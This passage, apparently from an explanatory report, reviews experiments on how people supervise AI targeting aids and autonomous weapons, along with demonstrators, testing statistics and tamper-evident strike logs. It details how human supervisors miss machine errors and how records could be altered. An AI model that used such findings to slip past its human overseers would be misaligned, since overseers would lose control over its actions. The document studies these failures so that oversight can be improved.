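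The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% of rounds against 4.6%), while the civilians' rate barely changed. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other. Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust, but that would require the descriptions to be accurate. An officer who responds to test results in this way relies on whoever reports them to do so accurately.

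Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people underuse AI more than they overuse it. That figure is unreliable because they count everyone who did not switch answers as having rejected the advice, and the number of rounds they analysed is about what one would expect if they included rounds in which the AI only confirmed the person's answer. In that case, someone who answered correctly and kept the answer after the AI confirmed it would count as averse to algorithms.

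### Trained operators over a night without sleep

Most participants in this research have never done the job that the experiment imitates. But *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 36 active-duty service members with formal training in finding threats on the sea floor in sonar images. They completed four sessions of up to three hours each while staying awake for about 24 hours. In three of the sessions, software drew dashed circles around possible targets, and the operators had to accept or reject each circle. The software missed some targets and marked some harmless objects. Its error rates, which the researchers could not disclose for security reasons, matched those of systems now in use.

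The cueing did not make the operators more accurate. Their accuracy held steady through the night, but as they tired they became more confident in their false alarms, so their confidence ratings were a worse guide to which detections were real. This matters because the navy uses such ratings to decide what to send to investigate or destroy an object. The operators' trust in the software also fell.

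Every operator did the session without cueing in the morning or early evening, when they were still alert. The study therefore cannot show whether tired operators would have performed just as well without the software. It does show that a commander could see a stable detection rate and miss a real decline in the supervisor.

### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much more deference than Kahn and colleagues did. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, they showed participants eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, the participant answered again, and then the participant decided whether to fire a missile. The robot said at the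 start that it could make mistakes. It disagreed with the participant at random in half of the trials, without processing the images.

| | Students in a laboratory | Online volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Reversed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Kept their answer when the robot agreed | 98.8% | 97.8% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
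| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The volunteers ended up doing worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen, and online, people reversed their decisions in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and 65.1% of those with a plain machine that displayed text. When the robot agreed with them, people became about 16 percentage points more confident, although its agreement carried no information.

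These reversal rates are high partly because of the task. Participants started out only about 55% confident, could not look at the evidence again and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. In the easier aircraft rounds, people could check the features against a guide. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble military target identification. It is closest to the position of a supervisor who has seen something briefly, has no second source and gets a conflicting answer from a machine, which could well happen to a soldier with a poor video link.

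Participants were more reluctant to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse. They may have resisted advice to kill more than advice to hold fire, but they did not resist it often enough to protect their accuracy.

### Advice about whom to protect

A supervisor may also have to judge whether an attack is worth its expected harm, a judgement that can't be scored against a known correct answer. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then faced an invented war dilemma with five options, ranging from saving all the civilians and sacrificing all the soldiers, with about 6 million deaths, to saving the soldiers and sacrificing all the civilians, with about 4 million.

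After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. When it then advised them to minimise civilian deaths instead, 28 of those 30 changed again. The robot and human assistants had about the same influence (49% and 48% of cadets changed their choice at first). Hardly any cadets wrote that they were simply following the assistant. They cited numbers of lives or the duties of soldiers, and their reasons changed with the advice.

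All the cadets heard the two pieces of advice in the same order, and no control group answered the question three times without advice. Some cadets may have changed their minds simply because they were asked to think again, and most ended at or near their original choice. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that a person in the loop contributes a settled moral judgement. If half of the cadets changed their answers when the adviser stressed one consideration, the software's designers have some influence over the proportionality judgement even if a human makes it.

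Researchers at TNO, a Dutch applied research organisation, studied moral decisions with a different method. van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, asked seven health professionals to assign patients to intensive care, a ward or home during a simulated pandemic with too few beds. The participants tried three ways of sharing the work:

- The software advised and the human decided on every patient.
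- The software took the routine patients and passed the morally difficult ones to the human, who could change the allocation.
- The software decided on every patient, using values that the human had given it beforehand, and the human watched without being able to intervene.

Participants felt in control when they made every decision. On a five-point scale, their sense of responsibility for the patients averaged 4.58 when the software only advised and 4.16 when it handled some of the patients. When it handled them all, they were uncomfortable and did not feel responsible for its decisions. Seven participants are far too few for these averages to be reliable, and all seven went through the arrangements in the same order. The interviews are more useful. The software's advice came from ten people without medical expertise, but several participants thought it represented what doctors in general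 would do, and said they took its disagreement as a sign to change their minds. "All those other doctors probably know best," said one.

Van der Waa and colleagues also proposed measuring three things in any such team: whether people feel in control, whether the team's behaviour follows the written rules, and whether it agrees with the people's own values. Feeling in control is not sufficient. The medical participants felt in control when the software only advised them, yet some were deferring to laypeople.

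### Why supervisors miss mistakes

Several of these problems reinforce one another. Checking takes time, so people who are short of time check less. One participant in the TNO study said they missed three other patients while reading one explanation. Armed forces often buy targeting software to decide faster, which leaves less time for supervision, though how long approvals take in real wars is disputed.

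Workload also affects situational awareness, which is a person's current picture of what is going on. When the TNO software took over some of the patients, five of the six people who tried that arrangement had trouble keeping an overview. The software's decisions filled beds they needed for their own patients, so they had to follow its work as well as do their own. Automating more of a task can reduce awareness further, because people who have stopped doing the work find it harder to step back in. The soldier with the loitering munition would have the same difficulty when alerted after looking at something else for twenty minutes.

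Good supervisors also need to trust a machine as much as its performance deserves, which researchers call calibrated trust. *Transparent systems, opaque results* found rather poor calibration. People followed an automated adviser in 74.6% of the trials in which its advice was sound and in 68% of those in which it was wrong. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites a threshold of 70–75% reliability, below which people may do worse with an aid than without one.

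More accurate software makes fewer mistakes, but its supervisors may catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. People who have seen a machine be right for weeks have little reason to check its next recommendation carefully.

The design of the interface determines what happens when the supervisor does nothing. An inattentive supervisor delays the strike if the software must wait for approval, but allows it if the software proceeds unless someone objects. In the TNO experiment, the software kept the patients it had claimed unless the human took them back, and two participants let it do so without reading its reasons. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, finds that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among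 highly trained pilots. Organisations can also set a default. Horowitz and Kahn point out that established practice in US Patriot missile units favoured automatic settings before two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that designers of military software should treat its effect on accountability as part of their job.

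### What a reviewer's approval adds

In a hypothetical case, targeting software makes 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong. A reviewer catches 3 of the wrong ones and misses 7. How much the review helped also depends on how many sound recommendations the reviewer rejected.

| Reviewer | Sound recommendations approved | Wrong recommendations approved | Share of approved that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
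| Nobody | 90 | 10 | 10% |
| Catches 3, rejects no sound ones | 90 | 7 | 7.2% |
| Catches 3, rejects 9 sound ones | 81 | 7 | 8.0% |
| Catches 3, rejects 27 sound ones | 63 | 7 | 10% |

The reviewer in the bottom row rejects 30% of correct recommendations and 30% of incorrect ones, which is no better than rejecting them at random. Fewer strikes take place, so fewer go wrong, but each approved strike is as likely to be wrong as it would be without review. A government that reports only how many recommendations its officers rejected therefore reveals little about how well they supervise.

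The participants in *Transparent systems, opaque results* came fairly close to that row. Someone who approved 74.6% of sound recommendations and 68% of wrong ones would catch about 3 of the 10 errors and reject about 23 of the 90 sound recommendations. Of the recommendations they approved, 9.2% would be wrong. The participants' task was not targeting, so these figures only illustrate what such rates would mean.

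Review also has to keep up with volume. If 10% of recommendations were wrong and staff caught 30% of the errors, 7 wrong recommendations would pass in a batch of 100, and 70 in a batch of 1,000. If the software led the same staff to review 1,000 in the time they had spent on 100, they would probably catch less than 30% of the errors, because they would have a tenth of the time for each recommendation.

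For the loitering munition that searches 10 km², a supervisor who stopped 30% of wrong choices would reduce the chance of at least one wrong strike from 18% to about 13%. Searching a quarter of the area, with no supervisor, would reduce the chance more.

### Training, explanations and delay

The West Point results are the best evidence here that training may help, but they do not come from a test of training, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets were better at the task from the start, all served in one country's army, and took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. Participants' scores on AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for group. Something about the cadets protected them, possibly their training, selection or motivation. An army could find out whether training helps by training a randomly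 chosen half of a group and then testing everyone. The survey by Horowitz and Kahn is a reason to do this before buying a short course, because people who knew a little about AI relied on it more than people who knew nothing about it.

Explanations did little in the TNO experiment, mostly because participants did not read them. They said the text took too long to read, and some suggested pictures instead. Afterwards they still rated the explanations mildly useful, at 3.38 out of 5. User ratings are evidently a poor way to find out whether explanations help people catch errors. Kahn and colleagues cite research that favours designs which prompt people to verify the output themselves. According to that research, simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust.

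Another proposal, from Holbrook and colleagues, is to slow supervisors down by making them deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or by showing it only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals, but they did not test the measures on decisions about threats. Their own results give some reason to doubt the proposal, because participants had unlimited time to consider the image and had to commit to an answer before the robot gave its own, yet most still changed their answer when the robot's was different. A delay is likely to help more if supervisors can use it to get new information, such as another camera angle, than if they can only think harder about an image they are starting to forget.

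### Are students and volunteers a guide to soldiers?

Armed forces can fairly object that undergraduates and online volunteers have no training, no experience of the equipment and no responsibility for the outcome. Horowitz and Kahn argued that there was no reason to expect the public to differ from military personnel in identifying aircraft. Their later work with Samotin counts against this, since the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often. Quoting the 58% or 67% from Holbrook and colleagues as the error rate of a military crew would therefore be a misuse of the figure.

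Beyond that, the objection is weak. The trained sonar operators became less able to tell their good detections from their bad ones, and half of the cadets with a long-standing assistant changed a moral judgement on its advice. Experience with a system that is usually right could also make supervision worse. Laboratory experiments leave out danger, noise and superiors who want a quick answer, all of which seem more likely to hurt supervision than to help it. However, real crews can ask a colleague, while most of these participants were alone. Trained personnel probably do better than the public but still miss a substantial share of errors, and nobody can yet say what that share is for a particular weapon and crew.

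The results from cadets are also incomplete evidence, because cadets are not yet officers. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with non-commissioned officers, other services and people in mid-career. They also note that their test covers only errors of commission. Errors of omission, such as failing to notice civilians whom the software did not flag, may be more dangerous when someone is supervising an autonomous weapon.

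The experiments described here also leave a gap on targeting aids built on language models. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tests how well several language models keep to the law of targeting in simulated conflicts, but without human supervisors. A fluent written argument for a target could persuade an officer more than a circle on a screen does, or it could give the officer more to check. None of these experiments can show which effect it would have.

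### How the findings reached delegates

Delegates have mostly learned about this research second-hand. In their 2020 report, SIPRI and the Red Cross told them that people supervise machines badly, and UNIDIR has discussed trust in military AI in its work on confidence-building. Outside the Geneva talks, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI by October 2024. It asks them to train personnel to reduce the risk of automation bias. By May 2025 the Geneva group's provisional text also mentioned the bias, as Kahn and colleagues note, and asked for measures against it "as much as possible".

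The general warning had therefore reached the negotiators, but the measurements lagged behind the talks. The West Point cadets took their test in May 2025, the same month as the consultation where observers disputed the chair's claims about human supervisors. Kahn and colleagues published the results a year later, about four months before the group adopted its final report.

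## Demonstrators, trials and the statistics of weapons testing

A soldier can supervise a loitering munition only as well as the screen, the controls and the available time allow. Several governments have therefore paid for attempts to build human control into a system and show it working. Some produced a demonstrator, a working model built to show that an idea is feasible. Others produced procedures, experiments or test plans. Very few produced the error rates a weapons tester would ask for, which take far more trials to estimate than most people expect.

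### Control as a chain of procedures

Australia argued in its "system of control" paper of March 2019 that earlier decisions can provide enough control, so a person need not control the moment of impact. *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (Sanders, 2024) illustrates the idea with a rifle. The government decides to buy it, testers check how it performs, lawyers check that its use would be legal, instructors train the soldier, and commanders limit when the soldier may fire.

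*Meaningful human command* (2023) arranges human controls over weapons in nine stages, from the government's strategic priorities through testing and legal review to rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. An evaluation after each action feeds back into the other stages. Under its framework, testing includes verifying the software, measuring its reliability and identifying its limitations, and the armed forces must keep an auditable trail of their decisions. For a loitering munition, an official might decide years in advance that it must never search a town, because nobody could judge proportionality there beforehand.

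Sanders, a lawyer who served in the Australian Army for several decades, thinks the scheme is useful but incomplete. It mostly describes how a modern military already buys and uses weapons, so officers can follow it easily but can also adopt it without changing anything. With so many stages, each person may assume that obeying the law is someone else's job. Five years after the paper, Sanders wrote that Australia still had to specify what standards a machine must meet and which legal judgements humans must make.

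Australian defence scientists have tried to apply ethical principles to particular software. Devitt, Gan and colleagues, in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, reported on a workshop and grouped the issues under responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. The document is explicitly not an official position of the defence department. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, describe how the approach worked on Athena AI, a targeting aid that looks for people and objects that troops are not allowed to attack. Its classifier recognises non-combatants, protected symbols and signs of surrender or injury, and alerts the operator.

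The Athena team worked through scenarios written by a former military legal officer. They produced a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months, and a list of ethical risks and who must deal with each one. They also made "improved ethical decision making" a measure of the project's success, but the article gives no figures for it. Nor does the article report how often the classifier misses a surrender, or whether operators who use it would attack fewer protected people. Missed surrenders matter because an operator may take the absence of an alert as permission to fire, an error of omission. Roberson and colleagues, one of whom works for the company that makes Athena AI, describe an independent evaluation by government scientists as part of the testing that was to follow. They count business growth among the benefits of the process.

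Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, applied the same method to a command system that existed only as a concept. They based the concept on Allied IMPACT, a testbed built by Australia, Canada, the United States and Britain, in which one person had controlled 17 uncrewed vehicles. The Defence Science and Technology Group (2022), the Australian defence department's research agency, reasoned that each vehicle normally needs four people, so one person with AI support could replace "around 86 personnel", although four times 17 is 68. By the staffing formula SIPRI cited, 17 vehicles with one payload each would need 35 people. The trial shows that one person can direct such a fleet, but noticing that a vehicle has picked the wrong target is a different task.

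### A demonstrator that lost its aircraft

France, Germany and Spain planned the Future Combat Air System (FCAS) to replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from about 2040. Airbus, the German lead company, hired the research institute Fraunhofer FKIE and a smaller firm to build a model of how a human operator might work with FCAS targeting software. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes the model, which runs in a web browser.

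The user plays the operator of a drone that flies ahead of the main force to find enemy air defences. Military vehicles stand among civilian buildings. The software marks suspected air defence vehicles in the video, and the user confirms each one, rejects it or sets it aside for further investigation. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the software's answer. A method called LIME produces the heatmap by altering the image many times, recording how the classifier's output changes, and fitting a simple model to those changes. LIME suited this project because it does not need access to the classifier's inner workings, and Airbus supplied the classifier as a black box.

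A heatmap can reveal that a classifier relies on a bad shortcut. LIME's inventors deliberately trained the wolf-and-husky classifier described earlier to be flawed, and their explanations showed that it was using the snow. The bright area on the loitering munition's screen might similarly fall on the mud around a vehicle instead of its turret. But no heatmap can show that the crew has surrendered, and a hurried supervisor might take a bright patch on the turret as proof that the vehicle is a tank.

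The demonstrator could have tested this, because its designers used synthetic video from an Airbus pilot-training simulator and so knew what every vehicle was. They could have shown the heatmap to half of the users and compared how many wrong detections each half caught. The software collects users' reactions, but Osswald and colleagues report none of them and present the demonstrator as a basis for discussion. When Fraunhofer FKIE announced the contract in *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, it stated a larger goal, to lay the foundations for "future certification, admission and ethical approval of FCAS". In their slides *Ethics by Design fuer FCAS*, Grohs and Koch (2023) proposed extending the work to the network that would link the aircraft.

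In June 2026 Germany and France dropped the joint fighter at the core of the programme (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The companies had been unable to agree, according to Euronews' *France and Germany abandon joint fighter jet project* (2026). The demonstrator can no longer serve its original purpose of preparing for the fighter's approval, but it may still be useful for teaching and debate.

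### Soldiers, robot dogs and a way to measure control

TNO has also studied who in a team of people and machines makes the morally important decisions, and when. Its paper *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes prior control, which people exercise before a problem arises, from real-time control, which they exercise as it happens. Prior control leaves more time to think, but people must rely on older information than they would have in real time, when they may have only seconds to decide.

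TNO's "team design patterns" are reusable plans for dividing work between humans and machines. In one pattern, a drone surveys an area alone until its human partner notices civilians and takes over. In another, the human forbids low flight over civilians before take-off, and the drone keeps to that rule. TNO's principle is that machines may carry out moral decisions but never make them. A guided torpedo clearly meets this principle. A mine that waits for the acoustic signature of a certain kind of ship is a harder case, and van Diggelen and colleagues concede that nobody can clearly define the boundary between carrying out a decision and making one. The loitering munition is more like the mine, since nobody chose the particular vehicle it attacks.

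TNO tried some of its methods on eight soldiers in virtual reality. They walked on a treadmill through a fictional town after an explosion, searching for victims with the help of robot dogs. The robots were unarmed because the Dutch defence ministry, which had commissioned the project, did not envisage arming such robots. The soldiers wanted control, but some objected to approving many of a robot's actions. They felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and found it hard to be sure that a robot in front of them was not the enemy's. At a workshop a week later, they pointed out that a camera 70 centimetres above the ground would miss things that a standing person sees.

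The researchers turned these complaints into requirements for the next design, such as better information about where each robot is and what it is doing. This is a good use of a small trial, because a single soldier can reveal a fault the designers overlooked. But the trial recorded the soldiers' impressions and did not test whether they would have stopped a robot from doing something wrong.

TNO's larger experiment did score decisions. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) gave the pandemic triage task from the earlier TNO study to 21 people with no medical background. Each sorted 16 patients alone, then did three more rounds with different forms of help from software. The order of those three rounds was random, which removed a weakness of the earlier study. The researchers used the three measures proposed in that study. They asked participants how far they had felt in control,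 had a medical expert judge which decisions fitted the official guidelines, and compared the decisions with values participants had stated beforehand.

Participants exercised more control and followed the guidelines more closely when the software advised them or handled only some of the patients. When it handled every patient, they reported less moral strain, so a supervisor who feels little moral strain may have stopped making decisions. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2025) found a similar pattern in experiments with 72 people, who rated human control higher when the software had less autonomy.

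Armed forces could use the three measures on the munition's crew, with a legal adviser in place of the medical expert. They would need to interpret the results cautiously. Van den Bosch and colleagues call compliance with guidelines a weak measure, because software can comply by coincidence while the human does nothing. TNO ran the experiment in February 2021 but did not publish the results until January 2025, a gap longer than the Geneva group's three-year mandate.

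### Trying to put a number on judgement

DARPA, the US defence department's advanced research agency, has paid for two relevant programmes. According to DARPA's *URSA*, one of them, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, was meant to help patrols in cities tell hostile people from innocent ones, with humans making the final decision on how to respond. In the method described by Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019), a drone that spots an unknown person gives a warning and observes the response, and may do this several times. Williams (2019) reported that the first phase paid four companies a combined $22.6 million.

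A panel of lawyers, ethicists and philosophers met every quarter and gave the engineers written guidance. Philip Root, the army officer who explained the programme to the government technology magazine FCW (2019), said that contractors "just want a number". *Day Zero Ethics for Military AI* (Daniels and Williams, 2020) gives an example of how law can become an engineering requirement. The law presumes that an unknown person is a civilian, so a system that is unsure must ask a human before it does anything that could cause excessive harm, and the engineers must allow enough time for the question and the answer. Daniels and Williams, who worked on URSA's legal and ethical analysis, stress that it was not a weapon. They also note a lack of research on how reliably software recognises certain human behaviours.

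That reliability would have to be very high. Suppose that 2 of the 1,000 people on a street are hostile, and that a system correctly classifies 95% of the hostile people and 95% of the innocent ones. It would flag about 52 people, and 50 of them would be innocent. Some people would also ignore a drone's warning because they were deaf or frightened, or did not understand the language. The rates in this example are invented, as DARPA's page on URSA sets out the programme's aims but gives no trial results.

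The newer programme, described in DARPA's *ASIMOV*, develops tests instead of autonomous systems. Its name stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. It is supposed to rate how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready a given system is to perform it. Contractors must build software that generates many variations of a scenario, of increasing difficulty. For the munition, a tank alone in a desert might be an easy case, and a tank next to a clinic, with a crew that may be surrendering, a hard one. Keller's *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* compares the idea to the Technology Readiness Levels that engineers have used since the 1970s to rate how mature an invention is.

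Someone has to decide which answers count as correct on the benchmark. DARPA makes adherence to the commander's intent a key part of it, but a system can carry out that intent and still break the law. The agency has an advisory group on ethics and law for such questions. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024, and Keller describes a 24-month programme, so on that schedule ASIMOV would finish around the end of 2026. DARPA's programme page describes what the benchmarks should do but contains no scores for any system.

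### From requirement to retest

Testing an autonomous weapon follows much the same sequence as testing other weapons. For the loitering munition it might go as follows:

1. The army writes requirements that a tester can check. "Distinguishes tanks from civilian vehicles" is too vague. "Wrongly accepts no more than 1 in 200 civilian vehicles, by day, in dry weather, over farmland" is testable. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in the United States propose turning ethical risks into "shall statements" of this kind, which a buyer can put into a contract.
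2. Engineers run the software on recorded and simulated images, mainly to find out where it fails.
3. Crews fly the munition over a closed range with real vehicles. It needs no warhead and does not have to dive, because testers can record which vehicles it would have struck.
4. Ordinary soldiers use it in a field exercise, with jamming, bad weather and too little sleep. Testers now measure the soldier and the munition together, including how often the soldier calls off a wrong strike in time.
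5. Once the army has fielded the munition, units report errors and near misses, and analysts compare them with the test results.
6. After any change to the software, testers repeat the old tests and add new ones for whatever changed.

Lawyers conducting the legal review need the results of steps 2 to 4. Sanders points out that they have more to check for an autonomous weapon than for a bullet. Besides how often it hits within a given distance of the target, they must check whether the software recognises the right objects and whether it will abort the strike if something else enters the blast area. Daniels and Williams describe the process as a spiral because a fault that appears late can send engineers back to the design.

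### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose that the munition flies past 300 civilian vehicles and wrongly accepts none. Its error rate could still be above zero, because a fairly unreliable munition might have been lucky. Let *p* be the true chance of an error on each vehicle. If the trials are independent, the chance of no errors in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

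(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 600 | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% |

The 300 trials without a failure therefore support an error rate of no more than 1%. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the army would need about 474 trials to support the same 1%.

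The chance of a wrong acceptance during a mission rises with the number of vehicles the munition examines. In the earlier example, it examined 40 similar civilian vehicles in 10 square kilometres. A commander who wants at most a 1% chance of any wrong acceptance on such a mission needs an error rate of about 0.025% per vehicle, and testers need about 12,000 trials without an error to support that rate.

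Such tests can also fail good weapons. If a munition's true error rate is 0.1%, ten times better than a 1% requirement, it still has about a 26% chance of at least one error in 300 trials. Manufacturers thus have a reason to prefer fewer trials and a looser requirement. Testers can run fewer trials if they count simulations or results from an earlier model of the weapon as partial evidence, but the conclusion then depends on how much weight they give that evidence.

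The same arithmetic applies to the soldier supervising the munition. To show that the soldier misses no more than about 10% of the munition's errors, testers would need to see the soldier catch 30 out of 30. If the munition errs on 0.5% of vehicles, it would have to examine about 6,000 vehicles to produce 30 errors. Testers would probably insert false detections to save time, but frequent errors keep a soldier watchful, so the test could make supervision look better than it would be in use.

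### When the test conditions no longer hold

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. The first assumption fails if the munition makes 300 passes over the same 10 vehicles in one afternoon. If its errors depend on the vehicle rather than occurring at random, the passes are equivalent to closer to 10 independent trials than 300, and 10 trials without an error support only an upper bound of about 26% on the error rate.

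The second assumption fails when the environment changes. If 270 of the 300 trials took place in dry weather and 30 in rain, the overall bound is 1%, but the bound for rain alone is almost 10%. Without trials in snow, there is no bound for snow. An army that tests a weapon in a desert has very little statistical evidence about how it will perform among farms in winter.

Random trials estimate how often a weakness appears by chance, so they cannot show how often it will appear when an enemy deliberately creates the conditions that cause it. If a particular tarpaulin causes a weakness that appears once in 10,000 random scenes, an enemy who discovers this can cover every truck with one. Enemies who know what a munition is designed to detect may also park armoured vehicles near civilians.

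If the software continues to learn after launch, the munition in use is no longer the one that passed the test. Engineers can avoid this by freezing the software before the trials, but they will want to update it when the enemy adapts. Strictly, each update resets *n* to zero. In practice, testers rerun old cases and assume that the unchanged parts still behave as before, which is risky with neural networks because retraining on one type of vehicle can alter the response to others. Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg (2026), in *Human Responsibility and Accountability*, call for continuous legal review of "materially modified systems". Someone would still have to decide which modifications are material, and a frequently updated weapon might be under review constantly.

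A computer can simulate a million engagements overnight, and if none fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.0003%. That bound applies only to the simulated world. If dust on the lens causes an error on 1 flight in 100, and the simulator leaves out dust, the real rate is at least 1% however many simulations the engineers run. They can check a simulator by running the same cases on a range and comparing the results. Geneva delegates later disagreed over the phrase "realistic simulations", which has no definite meaning for a tester without such checks.

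It seems reasonable to require a higher standard of proof for a munition's software than for a soldier, because soldiers differ from one another, whereas a software fault is in every copy. If a new paint scheme on ambulances confuses one munition, it will probably confuse all of them on the same day. Military officers could rightly point out that soldiers also make mistakes, yet nobody demands 3,000 clean trials from an infantryman. The shared fault justifies a higher standard for software, but it does not establish that any particular number of trials is the right one.

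### What a demonstration can prove

One successful run is enough to prove that something is possible. The FCAS demonstrator proved that a display can combine a target detection with an explanation and leave the decision to a person. Allied IMPACT proved that one operator can direct 17 vehicles. Negotiators can use such results to refute a delegate's claim that a control measure is technically impossible.

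Demonstrations cannot establish a low failure rate. By the formula above, one run without a failure supports only the claim that the rate is below 95%. The people who stage a demonstration also usually choose the scenario and know the equipment well, so their success is weak evidence of how an exhausted crew would perform in combat. Failures are often more informative, as when TNO's soldiers lost track of their robots in an exercise designed to help them.

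A demonstration also cannot show how other armed forces would use the weapon. Much of Australia's system of control consists of Australian lawyers, training and orders. A buyer could acquire the same munition without any of these, or switch off the geofence. Goalkeeper, a Dutch naval gun that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, is a similar case. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider its automatic mode acceptable on open water, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. The same gun would pose a different risk in a port, and its record at sea would not show how large that risk is.

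### Demonstrations in Geneva

Australia's 2019 paper is the clearest example of a state presenting its own control measures to the Geneva group as working practice. Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* notes that Australia submitted it alongside a 2018 paper. An earlier statement by the Australian Permanent Mission in Geneva, *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, makes the purpose fairly plain. It called a ban "premature" and asked for talks "more grounded in the realities" of military conflict, including how modern armed forces exercise control. The 2019 paper supported that position by describing procedures already in place. It did not report a trial, and other delegations could not use it to check how well the procedures work.

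The demonstrators are much less visible in the formal record. None of the 2025 working papers listed by Reaching Critical Will has the FCAS demonstrator, TNO's trials, Athena AI, URSA or ASIMOV in its title. The governments behind these projects instead sponsored the paper on the "human element" and the draft articles described earlier. Australia's expert presentations in March 2024 came closer to testing, because they dealt with legal review.

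Horan and colleagues, writing for a think tank in The Hague shortly before the November 2026 review conference, found that the Geneva group's final report places few direct obligations on the companies that develop autonomous capabilities. They want a structured way for industry and independent experts to inform future rules. Companies often hold the results of the early simulations and range trials, and the group has no power to ask for them.

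## Records that trace a strike back to its causes

Tests can estimate how often a munition will strike the wrong vehicle. After a real mistake, someone has to find out why the munition struck that vehicle and whether anyone could have prevented it. One way to do this is accountability tracing, in which investigators reconstruct the attack from records and link each decision that contributed to it with a person or organisation they can ask for an explanation.

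### What a useful record holds

Suppose a loitering munition is searching 10 square kilometres of farmland for armoured vehicles. When its software reports a match, a soldier watching the video has four seconds to call off the dive. The munition hits a tractor and kills the driver. The table lists what a good record would contain, with invented entries for this strike.

| The record should hold | Entry for this strike |
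|---|---|
| Sensor input | Infrared images of the vehicle, as the software received them |
| Software and model version | Version 4.2, installed two days earlier in place of 4.1 |
| Mission settings | 10 km², 30 minutes, armoured vehicles, minimum score for a match 80 (normally 90) |
| The software's proposal and confidence | "Armoured vehicle", score 83 |
| What the soldier saw | A box around the vehicle, in a picture that froze for three of the four seconds |
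| Who approved what | A captain approved the settings; the soldier launched the munition and did not call off the dive |
| Times | Match at 14:21:07, dive at 14:21:11 |

The images show a tractor with its front loader raised, so the software was wrong. Engineers run the same images through the old version, 4.1, which gives the tractor a score of 71, too low to flag it as a target. The update therefore contributed to the mistake. The captain's decision to lower the minimum score also contributed, because the new version would have rejected the tractor at the usual minimum of 90. A working video link might also have prevented the strike, but nobody can be sure what the soldier would have done with three more seconds of video.

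Investigators can question someone about each of these findings. The captain may have lowered the minimum because the munition had failed to attack a real tank that morning, a reason that would not appear in the log. Whoever approved the update can say which tests they repeated. Somebody also decided, perhaps years earlier while working for the manufacturer, that the munition should continue its dive when the soldier's picture freezes, and no log of the mission would contain that decision.

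Engineers can rerun the software only if they have the exact version and the images as it received them. Compressed video may look the same to a person but produce a different score. Engineers also need test results to establish how often the software is right, because a score of 83 does not necessarily mean that it is right 83% of the time.

### Making the record hard to change

An officer who wanted to protect the captain could change the recorded minimum from 80 to 90, making it look as if the munition had failed to follow its settings and shifting the blame to the manufacturer. Engineers can make such changes detectable with a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one.

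In a hash chain, the computer calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous hash together. With H as the hash function, three entries give:

*h*₁ = H(entry 1)

*h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2)

*h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

A toy function can show the effect. It adds the entry to the previous hash, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits.

| Entry | Original record | Hash | Altered record | Hash |
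|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimum score | 80 | 80² = 6,400, so 400 | 90 | 90² = 8,100, so 100 |
| 2. Tractor's score | 83 | (400 + 83)² = 233,289, so 289 | 83 | (100 + 83)² = 33,489, so 489 |
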